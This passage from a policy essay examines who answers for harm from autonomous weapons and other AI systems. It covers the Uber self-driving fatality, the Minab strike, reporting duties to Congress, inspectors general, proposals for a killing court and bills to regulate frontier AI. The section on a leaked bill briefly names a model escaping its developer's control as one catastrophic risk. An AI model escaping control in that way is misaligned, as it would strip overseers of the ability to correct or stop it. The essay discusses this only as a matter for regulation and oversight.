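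Minab also suggests that organizations can produce such a gap without an autonomous weapon. An analyst used the wrong program, several reviewers missed the change, officials were years late replacing a target database from the 1980s, and commanders were in a hurry. Most of these people contributed a little to a terrible result. The reported decision to bypass the warnings stands out because it looks like an ordinary human fault.

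### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which an organization finds somebody to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. That part protects the people inside the car, whereas the operator protects the technology and the company by absorbing the blame, even after having little control over what happened.

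On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, also examined the car and the company. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before taking emergency action, to prevent false alarms. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off while the computer was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

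The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

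This case fits Elish's theory only in part. Vasquez was partly to blame, since a driver who watched the road for most of the trip might have saved Herzberg. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked, with no colleague to notice if she stopped, so it was predictable that some driver would. The criminal case dealt with her lapse but not the company's choices, which made the lapse more likely and more deadly.

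The planner at the drone's headquarters is in a similar position. If the army records only who clicked "approve", an investigator will find little more than the planner's name. With records of the software's known faults, the planner's workload and any ignored complaints, the investigator could identify who created those conditions.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by naming the responsible party before anything goes wrong. Under Schiff's bill, every attack or category of attacks would have a designated commander who must answer for it under military and international law. Because that commander is a senior officer, the army couldn't easily shift the blame to a planner. The officer would also have a personal reason to ask for up-to-date patrol reports.

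Even with a named commander, a prosecutor would still have to show what that commander knew or neglected. It would be unjust to imprison an officer for an accident that no reasonable person could have prevented. The bill would work best as a basis for questions and discipline, with criminal charges reserved for those who ignored a danger.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car may legally drive itself, a company must take on the role of "authorised self-driving entity" and answer for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offenses while the car is driving itself. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or withdraw its authorization. It is a crime to give them false safety information or withhold safety information from them. Inspectors will investigate accidents to find the causes, without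 assigning blame.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The government has been aiming to bring the whole system into force in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers authorized cars and hers was a prototype on test.

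An army could copy part of this by making one office answer for how the drone's software behaves, including after updates. Finding a regulator who can punish that office would be difficult. A British transport official can withdraw a carmaker's authorization, but an army that regulates itself might prefer to blame the planner rather than the office.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should compensate victims of serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove fault. People who deserve punishment would still face war crimes charges, while "war torts" would cover wrongful harm that nobody intended. The farmer's family could receive compensation even if the commander had done everything right. Having to pay for each mistake would also give the state a financial reason to buy a more accurate drone.

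The main objection is that a rich state could keep killing farmers and pay for it, since the payments might be small compared with the cost of the war. States are also unlikely to accept a duty to pay, particularly if their enemies do not, and somebody would have to create a court or claims commission to enforce it. Crootof's proposal therefore can't replace criminal law or limits on use, though it could help families who get nothing from either.

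Nayak and colleagues propose similar treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons, but with an exception. A state would answer for the harm its weapon caused unless the weapon had met a set standard of human control and the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. The exception would protect states that had taken care, but it would leave victims without compensation after a serious malfunction, when they may find it hardest to prove that anyone was at fault.

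Even a no-fault compensation scheme requires proof of whose weapon caused the harm. If a claims commission had to wait for the state's cooperation, a state that refused to admit a strike could delay payment for years. A better rule would let the commission decide on the available evidence if the state withheld its own. Under that rule, the missile fragments and a list of 157 names might be enough to support the claims of the families in Minab.

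## Choosing who oversees from outside

A commission that judged the Minab families' claims would do them little good if the Pentagon chose its members and set its budget. The hypothetical drone raises a similar problem because its testers, lawyers and approving officials all work for the department that wants to fly it. The White House's June 2026 memorandum left accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators. Nguyen and Horowitz assess that choice in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, agrees that commanders should be accountable but warns that this works only if the people enforcing accountability respect institutional checks.

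### Five tests for an overseer

- Independence: the people under scrutiny can't choose the overseer, fire it or cut its budget.
- Access: it can read secret files and raw data, not only summaries.
- Technical skill: it can tell whether the evidence supports what officials claim.
- Power to stop: it can halt a system or a use of it.
- Duty to publish: it has to tell the public what it found, even if it must leave out details.

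Passing all five tests is hard. An overseer who reads secret files usually has to promise not to publish them, and the people who best understand the software have often worked for the companies that sell it. The table applies the tests mainly to American institutions.

| Overseer | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to stop | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High, unless the majority protects its own president | Partial and often late | Low without expert staff | High but slow, through laws and money | Debates are public, secret briefings are not |
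| Court | High, because most federal judges serve for life | Only in cases that reach it | Low, relies on experts | High, if somebody has the right to sue | High, except in secret courts |
| Inspector general | Low, as the firings of 2025 showed | High | Medium, can hire experts | None, only recommends | Medium, because some reports stay secret |
| Independent regulator | Depends on how well the law protects its leaders | High if the law grants it | High if it can compete with industry pay | High if products need its approval | Depends on the law |
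| Outside auditor | Low if the company picks and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Often high | None, unless a law attaches consequences to its findings | Usually none |

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has passed three reporting laws on autonomous weapons, one in each annual defense bill from 2023 to 2025.

1. Under the 2023 law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons.
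2. Under the 2024 law, the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary must send the committees a yearly report through 2029. It must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, those they turned down, those still under review and those that received a waiver.
3. Under the 2025 law, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must report each waiver within 30 days, including how long it should last. The same law added legal reviews to the yearly report, so the lists should now include weapons that failed or skipped one.

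If the Pentagon complies, the committees should know whether senior review ever blocks a weapon, but the public can't tell whether it has complied. The first yearly report was due on December 31, 2025, and had to cover all previous years. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Nobody has to publish it, and no copy appears to be public. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons or was developing them. The report may have been late, the important facts may be in the annex, or the committees may have received the report and not released it.

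The revision of the directive tests the 2023 law. On July 24, Just Security described the revision as still pending. If the Pentagon met the White House's early September deadline, it had to give the committees an explanation by early October.

Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that it existed. They note that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee, so this is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

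Basumallik and colleagues also identify a gap in the waiver law. Suppose the deputy secretary waives senior review of the drone for six months, and the Pentagon tells Congress. If the deputy secretary later extends the waiver by two years, the law doesn't clearly require a second notice. Later yearly reports might not mention the waiver either, because each covers only the time since the previous report. Congress could close the gap by requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

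The laws also don't cover anything the directive leaves out. If the army buys the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon and locks its free-search function, the drone needs no senior review and no waiver, so it may not appear on any of the lists. The ranking program at headquarters probably won't appear either.

Reporting does not limit what the Pentagon may do. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls the waiver notices a small but critical step and points out that Congress did not restrict the waivers themselves. To stop a weapon, Congress could write parts of the directive into law or refuse to fund the weapon, options set out by the Congressional Research Service. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to check whether they still make sense.

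Individual members have much less power than committees, which can issue a subpoena or hold up money, as the Senate committee proposed to do over the Minab report. A senator acting alone can only make requests. On June 12, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the directive's revision, including whether the United States had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and asked for answers by June 26. NOTUS reported the week after he sent them that he hadn't heard back, though the deadline had not yet passed.

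Members of Congress may also struggle to judge the answers. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a bipartisan House task force recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies in December 2024 but acknowledged that not all lawmakers are AI experts. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would help by having the Pentagon's operational test director publish testing standards, including benchmarks for reliability. Lawmakers could then compare a weapon's results with a public standard without having to design one.

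### Watchdogs the president can fire

Inspectors general work inside government departments but report to both Congress and the department's head. They have better access to secret files than almost any other overseer. On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's Robert Storch. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reason for each removal that the law required.

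In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were illegal but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued. She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and fire them again a month later. Having to give notice may embarrass a president, who can still fire an inspector general once the notice period ends.

After the firings, the Pentagon's watchdog still published an unwelcome finding about Hegseth, who ran the department. In December 2025, under an acting head, it reported that he had created a risk to American forces by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone, and it released a redacted version of the report. But an investigator with a career ahead may hesitate over the next such report. Two months before the December report, Hegseth had called the inspector general system "weaponized" and ordered changes to the way it handled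 complaints.

The office had limits before 2025 as well. The defense secretary can block an investigation involving operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but must then explain the decision to Congress. An inquiry into how the drone chose its targets could easily fall into that category.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews government counterterrorism programs, has had influence even though it cannot stop any of them. In January 2014, after the board had read the secret files, its majority concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis. The board published its reasons, and Congress ended the program the next year.

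In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only one member remained, and the board needs three to open new investigations or issue reports as a body. A judge ruled in May 2025 that removing two of the members was illegal, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. An inspector general's office is less vulnerable to removals because it can carry on under a deputy. Congress could reduce the risk for a board by letting the remaining members and staff finish and publish work already under way when it loses its quorum.

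### A court to approve killings

A judge with life tenure is harder to remove. In 2013, after the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, some senators proposed requiring a special court's approval before the government killed an American, but Congress never created the court. Senator Angus King of Maine objected to the executive acting as prosecutor, judge, jury and executioner. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, also favored giving a judge or a panel some role.

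The proposed killing court was modeled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress established in 1978 to approve wiretaps on suspected spies. The chief justice assigns 11 ordinary federal judges to the surveillance court for up to seven years. They meet in secret and usually hear only from the government, though since 2015 they have been able to ask outside lawyers to argue the other side of new legal questions. The killing court would have examined the evidence that a person was a dangerous enemy and that troops could not capture him.

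Supporters argued that an independent person should check an irreversible act. They said the government would have to write down its evidence, and a judge could test claims such as the CIA's mistaken belief that Abu Zubaydah was a leader of al-Qaeda. They also thought a judge's approval would reassure the public more than an opinion from lawyers who work for the president.

Jeh Johnson, who had just left as the Pentagon's top lawyer, saw some value in having judges approve strikes in advance but doubted that it would work. Whether a threat is imminent and whether capture is feasible can change by the hour, so an approval might be out of date before the strike. He also thought many judges would be reluctant to sign death warrants in secret after hearing only one side. James Robertson, a former member of the surveillance court, objected that the Constitution gives judges the job of settling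 disputes, and that a secret request to kill someone has no opposing party.

The surveillance court's record supports both sides. From 1979 through 2012, it rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, which suggests little scrutiny. But its presiding judge reported in 2013 that the court had forced substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received over three months. Counting only rejections would miss these changes, just as it would miss a weapon that engineers redesigned to pass review.

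Judges could instead examine a killing afterward. The law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed that Congress let families sue for damages, which would give the court two opposing sides and a fixed set of facts. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2006, when it declined to ban all targeted killings but required an independent investigation after each one. Neither approach can save someone who was wrongly on the list, but both can make officials more careful about whom they target next.

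The 2013 proposals concerned a few named people and would not suit a system that makes thousands of choices. If 11 judges divided the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran and spent half an hour on each, every judge would need more than 45 hours. Judges could not review the drone's targets in advance, because nobody knows which trucks it will find.

A court could instead approve the procedures. The surveillance court already does this under Section 702, a 2008 law on collecting the communications of foreigners abroad. Once a year, it reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling their data, but not the individual targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024. This kind of review can be an effective check. In 2011, the court learned from the government about a problem with the National Security Agency's collection. It found that the agency had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic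 messages a year, and the agency had to change its practice.

For the drone, a judge could approve a maximum flight time, a type of terrain and an error rate, and require the army to report every attack on a civilian vehicle. The approval would lapse if errors exceeded the approved rate. But the judge would rely on the army to find its own mistakes, because a judge can't inspect a burned-out truck in another country. Without independent investigators, the approval could become a stronger version of the golden shield, because a judge would have approved the whole fleet. Most versions of the 2013 proposal also protected only Americans, so the court would have had no duty to consider the farmer.

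### Regulating frontier AI companies

Congress has not yet created a regulator for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Three proposals from 2026 would give outsiders different amounts of power over those companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with other members of both parties in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set duties for developers based on their size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also replace differing state rules with national ones.

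In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the Commerce Department proved to a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The department would also have to prove that the danger involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

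Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A rule against paying for a particular result wouldn't prevent this, because a company could hire a different evaluator the next year.

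Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects most strongly to the draft bill's court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

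Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. In its lawsuit over the supply chain label, a federal judge found that the government had punished it for its public criticism. An official who could block any model on their own authority might use that power against a company the president disliked. But a judge can protect a company without making the government prove an imminent catastrophe first. For example, the department could order a short suspension, which a court could review within days and lift if the evidence was poor. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

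*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gives a broader outline with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training before it produces a dangerous model. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

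Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees could find problems that a company leaves out of its reports. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and the White House accord encourages similar steps. But *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects Amodei's earlier comparison of such evaluators to bank regulators. Banks listen to their regulators because the government can punish them. An evaluator invited by a company can only complain, unless a law gives someone else the power to act on the complaint.

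Other critics want AI development slowed much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the outline a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Anthropic's delay illustrates how little one company can do alone. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

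None of these proposals would do much about the drone. It kills a few people at a time, far below the leaked bill's threshold, and its image-matching software isn't a frontier model. Even if a fleet killed hundreds of farmers, the cause would not be one of the three the bill covers.

### Who has to prove what, and when

Approval in advance makes the most sense when a mistake is irreversible and there is time to prevent it. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before they sell it. This keeps useless drugs off the market, but patients wait longer for good ones. Inspection afterward is faster and lets inspectors examine what happened, but by then someone may have died.

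Advance approval can also create false confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, using authority they still had after approving the plane. The drone's approval should likewise be easy to suspend after a suspicious attack.

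The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the drone has made no mistakes in 40 trials at night. That rules out an error rate above about 7%, but doesn't show whether the rate is above or below 1%. The drone stays on the ground if the army must prove that the rate is below 1%, but flies if an overseer must prove that it is above 1%. The burden should usually fall on the organization that wants to use the system, because it controls the tests and can run more of them. The government can reasonably carry more of the burden when it wants to punish a company or shut down a product already in use.

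### Secrecy, and one overseer or several

Overseers can publish more than they often do. American intelligence agencies release the number of Section 702 targets every year without naming anybody, and the surveillance court has published redacted opinions that criticize the agencies. Congress could demand similar totals for autonomous weapons by requiring the Pentagon to post the unclassified part of its yearly report.

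Britain puts approval and inspection of surveillance in one office. Under a 2016 law, a senior judge must confirm a minister's approval of the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and inspectors from the same office later check how the agencies used them. The office publishes a yearly report that describes serious errors. Its inspectors know exactly what the judges allowed, but they might hesitate to expose a bad approval by their own colleagues.

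The Netherlands divided oversight of surveillance between two bodies. One approves surveillance beforehand, and the other supervises it and can criticize what the first approved. But the intelligence agencies complained that approvals were too slow and rigid for operations against foreign hackers, and a temporary law in 2024 moved some of the checks from the first body to the second. When there are several overseers, each can also assume that another has looked at a problem, as the reviewers of the Minab site may have done.

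For the drone, several bodies with separate jobs seem safer than one powerful regulator. Technical experts outside the army could approve the error rate and the permitted terrain, an inspector general could investigate deaths, and a congressional committee could cut off funding. Each would need the right to see the others' files, or the army could give them conflicting accounts. The arrangement would cost more and sometimes delay a useful weapon, but a president could not disable it just by firing three people.
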